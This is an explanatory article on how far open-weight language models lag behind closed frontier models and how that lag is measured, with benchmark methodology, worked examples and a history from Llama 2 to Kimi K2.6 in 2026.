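# How far open-weight AI models trail the frontier, and what that means for user control

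## Open weights, the frontier and how a lag is measured

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and people can use it only through an app or a paid programming interface. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest language models closed, while several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, publish the parameters of theirs. Open-weight models usually reach a given level of ability some months after closed ones, so anyone who insists on a model they can keep and run themselves has to accept that delay. Published estimates of the delay in the first half of 2026 range from about three months to about ten. Part of that range comes from the choice of tests, and a good part from how each analyst defines "behind".

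### What a download contains

A language model is a long calculation. It takes in text as numbers, combines them with billions of stored values, and produces a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The stored values are called weights, or parameters, and training sets them. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, distinguishes the weights from the architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses them) and from the inference code that runs the calculation. A download needs all three to be useful. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) calls a model open-weight only if its makers supply the complete weights, the tokenizer that cuts text into pieces, a full account of the architecture, and enough code to compute the output probabilities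 for any input.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed the usual course of an open-weight release. The company offered K3 on its own platform from 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Once the weights were public, anyone with enough hardware could run K3 without dealing with Moonshot, but this requires far more than a home computer.

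Downloaded weights stay the same, whereas a closed model can change without a change of name. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of identifying prime numbers on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% between OpenAI's March and June 2023 versions of each model. OpenAI no longer offers either of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the experiment. Users also reach a closed model through a system that may include hidden instructions, filters and web search, and an outsider cannot tell whether the model or the rest of the system produced a given answer. A user who has the weights can run the model on its own, read the probability it assigned to each possible output, and train it further on their own examples.

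### Open weights and open source

"Open-weight" and "open-source" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI grants four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To make those freedoms possible, the developer must publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled outsider to build something close to the original. The developer may withhold data that it cannot lawfully share, but must still describe them.

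Hardly any well-known release passes. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the required description of the training data. The European Open Source AI Index criticizes Meta for marketing its Llama models as open source while releasing very little beyond the weights, and it rates OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, as much more open. Someone with only the weights can run the model and train it further, but cannot find out what data it was trained on or train it again from scratch.

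Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, sorts open-weight models by licence into unrestricted, restricted-use and non-commercial ones. The newsletter Interconnected reports that K3's licence requires a company with revenue above 20 million dollars a year to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before reselling the model as a cloud service. This clause doesn't apply to private users, but it may affect which hosting companies offer K3.

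In its *Openness Index Methodology*, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, awards up to three points each for access to the weights, their licence, access to the training data, the data's licence, disclosure of the method, and the licence on the training code. It then rescales the 18-point total to 100. A developer who published weights under a completely free licence and disclosed nothing else would earn six points, a score of 33. Studies of the lag generally require only that the weights be available. Epoch AI, for instance, counts Meta's Llama 3.1-405B as open despite its restricted licence.

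User control is a person's power over the AI they use, and it has five parts. Choosing means picking the model and being free to switch. Keeping means staying with a version for as long as it is useful, whatever its developer does later. Inspecting means examining the model and its surrounding software to see what produced an answer. Changing means altering the AI's behaviour through new instructions, further training or different surrounding software. Confining means deciding which files, accounts and networks the AI can reach, and who sees the user's data. Access to the weights helps with all five, but where the model runs also matters a great deal. A local model runs on hardware the user owns, while a hosted open model runs on a company's servers. The user of a hosted model can move to another host but has to trust the current one with their data.

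### Months, points and two directions in time

The frontier at any date is the best score any publicly available model has reached by then. Unreleased models do not count, so open-weight models can trail the leading laboratories' in-house models by more than they trail the frontier.

The score gap and the lag both measure how far the best open-weight model trails the best closed one. The score gap is the difference in points between them on the same day. The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model reaching it. A score gap takes only two scores to compute, but it means little to anyone who does not know what a point is worth. A lag in months is easier to understand. To compute it, the analyst needs a history of closed models' scores and a rule for what counts as reaching a given score.

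OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed several of the same score levels 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis by the people who run the WeirdML coding benchmark, uses this case to distinguish two ways of measuring the lag. The backward-looking measure is the age of the closed model that today's best open model equals, so 4.3 months is the lag as of January. The forward-looking measure is how long open models will take to equal today's best closed model. By that measure, 4.3 months is the lag as of September, though nobody knew the figure then.

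Someone deciding whether to wait for an open model needs to know how long open models will take to match today's closed ones. This is hard to estimate from recent data because, for closed models released in the last few months, only the short lags have ended. Averaging completed lags by the closed model's release date would therefore make the current lag look shorter than it is. *How far behind are open models?* groups lags by the open model's release date instead, which keeps the current figure comparable with earlier ones.

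*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the lag as D − T, where D is the day a record-setting open model came out and T is the earliest day on which a proprietary model had scored at least as high. This number doesn't change until the next open record. Epoch AI instead computes a lag for every day and averages the results. The daily lag grows by a day for each day that passes without a better open model.

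### An invented example

Suppose seven models come out over thirteen months, all scored on the same test.

| Release date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Closed A | 50 |
| 1 February | Open P | 45 |
| 1 April | Closed B | 60 |
| 1 August | Closed C | 70 |
| 1 September | Open Q | 60 |
| 1 November | Closed D | 74 |
| 1 February, next year | Open R | 70 |

When Open Q is released on 1 September, it scores 60 and Closed C scores 70, so the score gap is 10 points. The backward-looking lag is five months, because Closed B reached 60 on 1 April. The forward-looking lag, from Closed C's release to the day an open model equals it, is six months, but this can't be known until Open R is released in February.

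Three months later, on 1 December, Open Q has not changed, but the closed model it equals is eight months old, and Closed D has widened the score gap to 14 points. The lag reaches ten months by the end of January, then drops to six the next day, when Open R is released. The release-day lags for this period are five and six months, but the daily average from September to January is seven and a half. In general, if an open model is released L months behind the frontier and the next one takes r months to appear, the average lag over the wait is L + r/2. Frequent open releases therefore shorten the average lag even when each new model is no closer to the frontier than the last.

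The lag also depends on the date from which it is counted. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open model available and counts from the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. Open Q's score of 60 was level with the frontier until Closed C came out on 1 August. Ignoring statistical noise, this rule gives a lag of one month on 1 September, while the release-day formula gives five. Both are defensible, since five months is the age of the closed model that Open Q equals and one month is the time since the frontier surpassed it.

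*How far behind are open models?* varies the method again. It sets thresholds on each test, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. Open P scored 45, and Open Q is the first open model to pass 50, 55 and 60. Closed Aّ had passed 50 eight months earlier, and Closed B had passed 55 and 60 five months earlier. Repeats of the same pair count once, so Open Q contributes two lags, one of eight months and one of five. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 received a data point of about ten months in this way on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. A reader objected that the model was never that far behind. The reply was that this was true, but the number was still valid because a gap of about ten months had existed until K2.5 closed it.

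### The Epoch Capabilities Index

All these methods need a score that can be compared across years, and a single test rarely works well for this. A test that was hard in 2023 is trivial by 2026, and every model from 2023 scores about zero on a test hard enough for 2026. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, addresses this by putting models and tests on one scale. Epoch AI maintains the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on 41 benchmarks (Epoch AI, *Overview*).

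The statistics come from item response theory, a method that educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

$$\text{performance}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

The left-hand side is the score, between 0 and 1, that model *m* should get on benchmark *b*. $C_m$ is the model's ability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI. $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, which determines how fast scores rise as ability passes difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The test hardly distinguishes among models far above that point, which all score close to 100%, or among models far below it, which all score close to 0%.

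WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on either test, a model has to gain 2 ln 4 ≈ 2.77 in the exponent. Dividing by the slope gives the required gain in ECI points, about 35 on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. A jump of 30 percentage points on ARC-AGI is therefore a much smaller advance in general ability than the same jump on WeirdML.

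A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the known scores. A model that has taken both an easy test and a hard one helps put those tests on a common scale, so that models that took only one of them can also be compared. Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks using 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

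The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would not change its predictions. Neither would doubling them all and halving every slope. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. An ECI score is meaningful only in comparison with others, and a difference of ten points is half the gap between those two models. Epoch estimates that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point corresponds to about 26 days. Scores also change when Epoch adds data and refits the formula. OpenAI's o3 scored 144 at its highest effort setting in Epoch's October 2025 table and 147 in the May 2026 table, which also merged the model's settings into one value.

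Ho and colleagues acknowledge that ability is not one number, but they defend the simplification by its results. Its errors follow a pattern, with several Claude models doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while some Gemini models show the reverse. A single ECI lag can also hide different lags for different skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists lags of three to seven months, depending on the skill and the period.

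### What uncertainty does to a lag

Each model's ability is an estimate, so it comes with an interval. In Epoch AI's table of May 2026, Kimi K2.6 is estimated at 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. The interval spans almost 11 points, or about nine months of progress at the frontier's recent pace, which is longer than most estimates of the lag.

Errors in the scores matter less for measuring a lag, which depends on which of two models is better, because errors in a shared test can move both scores in the same direction. Epoch therefore redraws its whole set of scores at random many times, refits the index each time, and compares the two models within each refit. It counts the open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. This rule is generous. An earlier version of the analysis, by Epoch AI in October 2025, counted DeepSeek-V2 as having caught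 up with GPT-4 although the index put it at 125 and GPT-4 at 126. For January to May 2026, the 5% rule gives an average lag of four months. Requiring the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher would give six months from the same data. The average score gap in that period was 8 points, or about seven months at 14 points a year, which is closer to the stricter rule's result.

Uncertainty about an open model's score also shortens the measured lag. The less certain the score, the more often the model will beat an older closed model by luck in the refits, and the sooner it passes the 5% mark. The threshold method errs toward a longer lag. The first model to cross a threshold is often one that had a lucky run, and testers tend to run more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances to cross early by luck.

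Missing results can also distort the measured gap. Under Epoch AI's current rules, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI. In October 2025, two strong open releases, gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2, had too few, and Epoch noted that the gap probably looked larger than it was. However, Epoch AI and others suspect that developers of open-weight models tune harder to public tests, which would inflate those models' scores and make the gap look smaller.

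### An average of scores

The other widely cited yardstick, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, is a weighted average and uses no statistical model of ability. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine evaluations for version 5.0.1, in four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Evaluation | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produce documents for long business projects | 15% |
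| | AutomationBench-AA | Complete workflows across simulated business apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer from long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Make changes to open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Carry out tasks at a command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific tasks at a command line | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve physics research problems | 10% |
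| General | AA-Omniscience | Recall facts (10%) and avoid inventing them (5%) | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer very hard exam questions | 10% |

Most of these produce a percentage, but AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, as used in chess, which rises and falls with the results of head-to-head comparisons. Artificial Analysis converts the rating to a score between 0 and 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, counting anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. A model rated 1,000 gets a quarter of the available credit, or 3.75 of the 15 points.

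An average is easy to understand and check, and all the models are scored on the same tests. But Artificial Analysis sets the weights by judgement, whereas the ECI uses the data to estimate how hard each test is and how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. And when the company replaces tests that have become too easy, the meaning of the scores changes. On 30 April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) listed GPT-5.5 at 60 and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 at 54. On 16 June, under version 4.1 of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed them at 55 and 43. The gap doubled from 6 points to 12 because the company had changed the index.

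A lag measured in months is less affected by such changes. It depends only on which model reached a level first, so rescaling the scores doesn't change it as long as the models stay in the same order. But old models need scores under the new version, and those can be scarce. Raschka (2026), who maintains a gallery of 110 model designs, found totals under version 5.0 for only 15 of them on 2 November 2026. Where old models do have new scores, as in yaroslavvb's data, the models of 2023 score close together near the bottom of a test suite built for 2026, and their order is largely noise.

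Both indices also test less than the full assistant a person uses. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, objects that the ECI relies on simple standard set-ups, which give a model a command line and a fixed allowance of text, rather than on the agent software that developers train their models to work in. Agent software, such as Claude Code, gives a model tools and permission to act. The Artificial Analysis index consists mainly of English text tasks, and the company tests speech separately.

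## 2023 to 2025: from more than a year behind to about three months

Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the 70-billion-parameter version as the first open model to approach the frontier. But Llama 2 scored 39.9 on the analysis's composite scale, far below even GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, which scored 75.7.

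The scale combines four tests: GSM8K (grade-school maths problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and MMLU-Pro (hard multiple-choice questions). For each test, Cloutier and colleagues set the best result of the period to 100, express every other result as a share of it, and average the four. Llama 2 therefore got about 40% of the best available score on average. Meta's own figures show a smaller gap on knowledge. Llama 2 scored 68.9% on MMLU, an older and easier set of multiple-choice questions, and GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%. The gap in programming was still clear, as Llama 2 scored 29.9% on HumanEval, GPT-3.5 48.1% and GPT-4 67.0%.

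The French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023. Mixtral uses only about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters for each word, which makes it fast for its size. Mistral reported that it matched or beat GPT-3.5 on most tests. RedMonk's *Open and Closed* (2026), an industry analyst's comparison of published scores, puts it at a little over 70% on MMLU, which is GPT-3.5's level. By that standard, open models took about a year to equal the original ChatGPT. Cloutier and colleagues put the gap at about twenty months, ending in July 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B scored 86 on their scale. They follow only a few selected models, so their estimate doesn't count any good open model they left out. They also include MMLU-Pro, a 2024 test that is harder on weak models than MMLU, which probably adds to the difference.

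### Sixteen months to match GPT-4

Open models took longer to match GPT-4 than Mixtral's quick progress might have suggested. For a November 2024 report, Epoch AI reviewed hundreds of notable models released since 2018, according to TIME. It compared open and closed models by their scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and by the computation used to train them. It concluded that the best open model was about a year behind. The first version of GPT-4 had been out for about 16 months when Meta matched it with Llama 3.1 405B, released on 23 July 2024.

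The average covers a wide range of gaps. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a policy paper on open-weight models, cites 5 to 22 months from the same report, depending on the task. For GPT-4, however, several other measurements are close to Epoch's. RedMonk counts 13 months until a Llama model equalled GPT-4 on HumanEval and on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 18 months until one of Alibaba's Qwen models did so on MMLU. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an earlier analysis of results on the WeirdML coding tasks, found that Llama's 405-billion-parameter model took more than a year to match GPT-4. On Epoch's later index, DeepSeek-V2 matched it in May 2024, after about 14 months. These results agree even though the tests differ in content and in who ran them, so "more than a year" looks solid for this one level of ability.

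These counts start on the day the public could first use GPT-4. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI had finished training it 218 days earlier, so nearly two years passed between then and the release of Llama 3.1.

### Llama 3.1 and the figure of 71 days

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the same Llama 3.1 405B just 71 days behind. That is the time between OpenAI's release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and the release of Llama 3.1. Raschka's chart also begins in May 2024. If it includes nothing older than GPT-4o, it can't show Llama 3.1 as equal to an older model, so 71 days is the longest lag it could show for Llama 3.1.

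The starting date probably isn't the whole explanation, because Epoch AI's index leads to the same closed model, GPT-4o. In Epoch AI's October 2025 table, Llama 3.1 405B scores 128.1, between Claude 3 Opus (126.8), which Anthropic released in early March 2024, and GPT-4o (128.4). Raschka used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*. Both indexes are based on item response theory, so some agreement is to be expected. In RedMonk's comparison of raw scores, a Llama model also equalled GPT-4o on HumanEval within two months.

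The figures of 71 days and 16 months can both be right because they refer to different closed models. It took 16 months to reach GPT-4's level, while GPT-4o, the best closed model that Llama 3.1 could equal, was 71 days old. Oddly, the two closed models were close in ability. On Epoch's index, GPT-4 scored 126, Llama 3.1 scored about two points higher, and GPT-4o scored less than half a point above Llama 3.1.

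Open models improved a great deal in 2024, but the gap also narrowed because the frontier had barely moved. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the top score on Epoch's index rose by about four points. Cloutier and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI building GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mainly to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster. When the frontier is this flat, an error of a point or two in an open model's score can change its estimated lag by a year.

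Llama 3.1's 71-day lag depends on the index used, and in a third series, from yaroslavvb, the lag is at least 141 days. This series uses version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with tests chosen for the models of 2026. On that index, DeepSeek V3, which came out five months after Llama 3.1, beat every earlier open model but only equalled Claude 3 Opus. Llama 3.1 therefore scored below Claude 3 Opus, which had been released 141 days before it. Neither lag figure is very reliable to the day, and the order of old models on yaroslavvb's index is especially noisy.

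At the time, people mainly noticed that an open model was competing with the best models. *The State of the Art Is Open*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, described Llama 3.1 405B as a rival to the top proprietary models. Epoch's scores support that description for a short period. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was two points ahead, which is within the index's margin of error. Under Epoch's rule for ties, the lag was zero from Llama 3.1's release until 12 September, when OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini.

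### Why the tests changed with the models

Cloutier and colleagues use their first set of tests only for models of the GPT-4 generation, and judge later models on harder ones. They argue that every benchmark is useful only for a period, because developers work on it until most models score near the top. By RedMonk's count, for example, models had effectively solved GSM8K within 16 months of GPT-3.5's result, so DeepSeek's tie with Claude Sonnet at about 96% in late 2024 meant little.

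Separate scales have drawbacks, however. Scores from different periods can't be compared, and an open model can catch up on the old tests after the frontier has moved past them. This happened with DeepSeek V3, released on 26 December 2024, seven and a half months after GPT-4o. It scored 94.1 on the first scale, close enough to GPT-4o's 95.5 for Cloutier and colleagues to call it a match. By then OpenAI had a much stronger model, o1, released that same month. On Epoch's index, o1 scored 141 and V3 scored 132.

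### What o1 had introduced

Earlier chat models mostly answered at once, or wrote a few lines of reasoning first if the user asked. OpenAI trained the o1 models to write out long reasoning before answering, in which they try an approach, check it, and start again if it fails. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and the training process strengthens whatever led to a reward. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o solved about 12% of the problems on average and the full o1 model solved 74%.

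OpenAI did not publish o1's weights or explain how to build it, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. For a few months no open model came close. According to Epoch AI, o1 beat Phi-4, the best downloadable model at the time, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 29 points on the hardest level of MATH. In October 2024, investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicted that an open alternative would surpass o1 on a range of benchmarks within a year (Fortune, 2024). DeepSeek released its rival to o1 three months later.

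### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with its weights and a paper on the method. DeepSeek started with the base version of V3, which had learned to continue text but had no special training in reasoning. It then gave the model problems whose answers a simple program can check. For mathematics, the program compares the final answer with the known solution, and for programming, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. Nobody had to grade the reasoning itself, which makes the method cheap to scale.

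For each problem the model writes a group of several attempts, and each attempt *i* gets a reward $r_i$, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization, turns the rewards into an advantage for each attempt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}$$

Training then changes the weights to make the words in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes, which helps explain why a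 strong open reasoning model followed so soon after V3.

DeepSeek first trained a model, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone. During training, its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, its written reasoning grew longer, and it began to recheck its steps, although no one had shown it examples of this. But the reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained R1 on a few thousand readable worked examples before starting reinforcement learning. It then collected good answers from the model, added material on writing and general questions, trained on the mixture, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

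Users could also read all of R1's reasoning, unlike o1's, and R1's licence set almost no conditions. The full model was far too large for a home computer, but DeepSeek also published smaller models trained on R1's outputs. Epoch AI estimated that R1 cost about a thirtieth as much as o1.

### How close R1 came

Raschka puts R1's lag at 130 days, counted from o1-preview. On some tests the lag was shorter. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 79.2% for a version of o1 that OpenAI had released only five weeks before R1. RedMonk ranks R1 ahead of every other model, open or closed, on GPQA Diamond at its debut. That seems to conflict with DeepSeek's paper, which gives R1 71.5% and o1 75.7%, but RedMonk's data may not include the o1 result.

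R1 compared less well with o1 on other tests. For this period, Cloutier and colleagues switched to AIME problems, the very hard exam questions of Humanity's Last Exam and similar tests. R1 trailed o1 by 12.1 points on the resulting scale, a much smaller gap than the 35.8 points between Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo at the start of the previous period. DeepSeek closed the gap with o1 by updating R1 on 28 May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview's release. On WeirdML, whose unusual coding tasks are harder to prepare for, neither R1, its May update nor the other open models of that summer had caught up with o1 eleven months after o1-preview's release.

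Cloutier and colleagues derive a trend from these results, in which open models took half as long in each period as in the previous one to catch up with the period's first important closed model. The trend rests on one catch-up time per period, and they chose the periods, models and tests themselves. Their measure also leaves out closed models released after the first one in each period. When the updated R1 came out in May 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had already advanced the frontier.

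Cloutier and colleagues object more bluntly to the excitement about R1, writing that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". They give no usage figures, and taken literally the claim is too strong, since the search company Perplexity offered R1 to paying subscribers within days. But they have a point that the tests left out the long, messy work that companies were starting to pay for. R1 did best on questions with one short, checkable answer. Anthropic mostly stayed out of the contest over maths scores and turned Claude into the default coding agent.

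Results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems from public software projects, fit this account. RedMonk finds that all progress on it from May 2025 until early 2026 came from closed models. In early 2025, R1 was a few months behind the frontier for users who wanted help with a maths problem, but those who wanted an agent to maintain a codebase still had a long wait for an open equivalent.

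### Open leadership moves to China

Until the autumn of 2024, "the best open model" usually meant a Llama. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a guest lecture at Harvard, shows how quickly this changed in a timeline of key releases. Meta accounts for four of the eight entries in 2023 and 2024, the last of them Llama 3.1. From DeepSeek V3 to the end of 2025, the timeline lists seven moments or model families, six of them Chinese: DeepSeek's V3 and R1, Alibaba's Qwen3, MiniMax-M1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5.

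Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, isn't on the list. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025) ranks its larger version, Maverick, a close second among models that answer without long reasoning, behind DeepSeek's March update of V3, which came out less than two weeks before Llama 4. Cloutier and colleagues, however, blame Maverick for ending the optimism that R1 had started, and Özcan and colleagues also count it as a disappointment.

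In the same ranking, the top models without long reasoning in early 2025 were open, ahead of everything in that class from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Epoch's scores also show little or no lag in this class. The March version of V3 scored 136.2, the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched off, which was one month older. The frontier as a whole was higher only because of closed reasoning models.

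Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. That average is about twice Epoch's October 2025 average for open models. The best open models were American for much of the period, so open models could be close to the frontier even when Chinese models were far behind.

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The two models have about 120 and 20 billion parameters and a permissive licence. OpenAI reported that the larger one came close to o4-mini, its closed model from April, on reasoning tests. That would put the lag at less than four months. gpt-oss is the only American entry in Lambert's timeline for that year. OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later, so gpt-oss was near the frontier only briefly.

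Moonshot came closer in November with Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model of about a trillion parameters that can carry out hundreds of searches and other tool calls in a row. Moonshot reported that it scored 44.9% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5, the flagship model OpenAI had released three months earlier.

### Epoch's estimate of October 2025

A week before K2 Thinking came out, Epoch AI estimated that open models were 3.5 months behind on average (90% interval: 1.1 to 5.3). The average score gap was 7 points (interval 0 to 14), roughly the difference between o3 and GPT-5.

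Three months was an average over the whole history of the index and shouldn't be read as the lag in October 2025. Epoch drew one line for the best closed score over time and another for the best open score, measured the horizontal distance between them at each level of ability, and averaged the distances. The long wait for GPT-4's level and the brief tie of summer 2024 both went into the result. Applying the stricter release-day rule to Epoch's scores gives a different picture of how the lag developed:

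| Open model | Weights published | ECI | Closed model at or above that score | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 128.1 | GPT-4o, 128.4 | 2.3 months |
| DeepSeek V3 | 26 December 2024 | 132.3 | o1-mini, 136.8 | 3.4 months |
| DeepSeek V3, March update | 24 March 2025 | 136.2 | o1-mini, 136.8 | 6.3 months |
| DeepSeek R1, May update | 28 May 2025 | 139.6 | o1, 140.6 | 5.3 months |

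Some of these matches depend on a difference of less than a point, so the individual lags are rough. The large drop came in mid-2024, when open models reached a frontier that had been flat for over a year. Then reasoning models arrived, the frontier rose by 20 points between June 2024 and August 2025, and the lag lengthened again. So the lag doesn't seem to have fallen steadily from more than a year to three months. Open models stayed within about half a year of this fast-moving frontier, which is arguably more impressive than their tie with it in 2024.

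Epoch had too little data to establish the lag in October 2025. It had not yet scored gpt-oss-120b or MiniMax-M2, and the strongest open model on its index was the May update of R1. That model scored 10 points below GPT-5 and matched a closed model that was by then more than ten months old. By OpenAI's and Moonshot's own results, open models were three to four months behind on reasoning and search tasks at the end of 2025, while closed models were still extending their lead in agentic coding.

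## January to June 2026: four months or ten

Most of the strongest open-weight models of early 2026 came from three Chinese companies. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January and K2.6 in April. Z.ai released GLM-5 in February, GLM-5.1 in April and GLM-5.2 in June. DeepSeek released V4, its first new design since V3, in April. Two careful studies that spring gave different estimates of how far such models trailed the frontier. Epoch AI put the lag at four months. *How far behind are open models?* estimated four to six months from tests with published questions, but eight to ten from tests with private ones.

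### Epoch AI's four months

*The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) attributes the estimate to Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards. The estimate averages the daily lag from 1 January to 28 May 2026. The average score gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

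| Release date | Model | Weights | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | Closed | 150.0 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 153.5 |
| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Open | 148.2 |
| 11 February 2026 | GLM-5 | Open | 146.6 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Closed | 157.7 |
| 7 April 2026 | GLM-5.1 | Open | 149.9 |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Open | 151.6 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Closed | 159.4 |

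At face value, these scores suggest a lag of more than four months. GLM-5.1 matched GPT-5, which was eight months old by then. K2.6 scored between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so closed models had passed its level five to eight months earlier. Epoch's average is shorter because its rule for ties is generous. The stricter rule, which compares only the best estimates, gives six months.

Small errors in the scores can also change the estimated lag a great deal. If K2.6 were two points weaker than its best estimate, it would be no better than GPT-5, and its lag at release would be more than eight months. The uncertainty in its score is much larger than two points.

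Epoch AI says the gap is slightly wider than in October 2025, when it estimated three months. But the October figure was an average over the period since January 2023, so it is a poor baseline for judging whether the gap grew over the winter.

### Eight to ten months on private tests

*How far behind are open models?* applies its threshold method to 17 benchmarks, which yield about 110 data points. Nine are public, including GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. The eight private ones include WeirdML, two versions of the ARC-AGI puzzles, and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

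The lag in both groups was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. The groups have no tests in common, so their agreement is some evidence that the trend is real. However, the score gap on Artificial Analysis's index narrowed from about 13 points to 6 in the year to April 2026. The index consisted mostly of public tests at the time. If frontier progress on those tests slows, the gap in points can shrink while the lag in months grows.

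The two studies roughly agree on public tests, where Epoch AI's stricter rule gives a lag of six months and the thresholds give four to six. They differ mainly in how much the private tests count. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

### Training on published tests

A model can score higher on a published test without becoming more capable in general. The questions and answers may end up in its training data, or its developer may train on very similar tasks and keep whatever raises the score. If developers of open models do this more than developers of closed models, public tests will make the lag look shorter than it is. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, assumes that leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks, because they want to appear close behind the best closed models,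 but calls it naive to attribute their success to this alone.

Self-reported scores push in the same direction. *How far behind are open models?* used public or self-reported scores for every open model that was first to cross a threshold on Humanity's Last Exam, because Epoch's data for that test included almost no Chinese open models.

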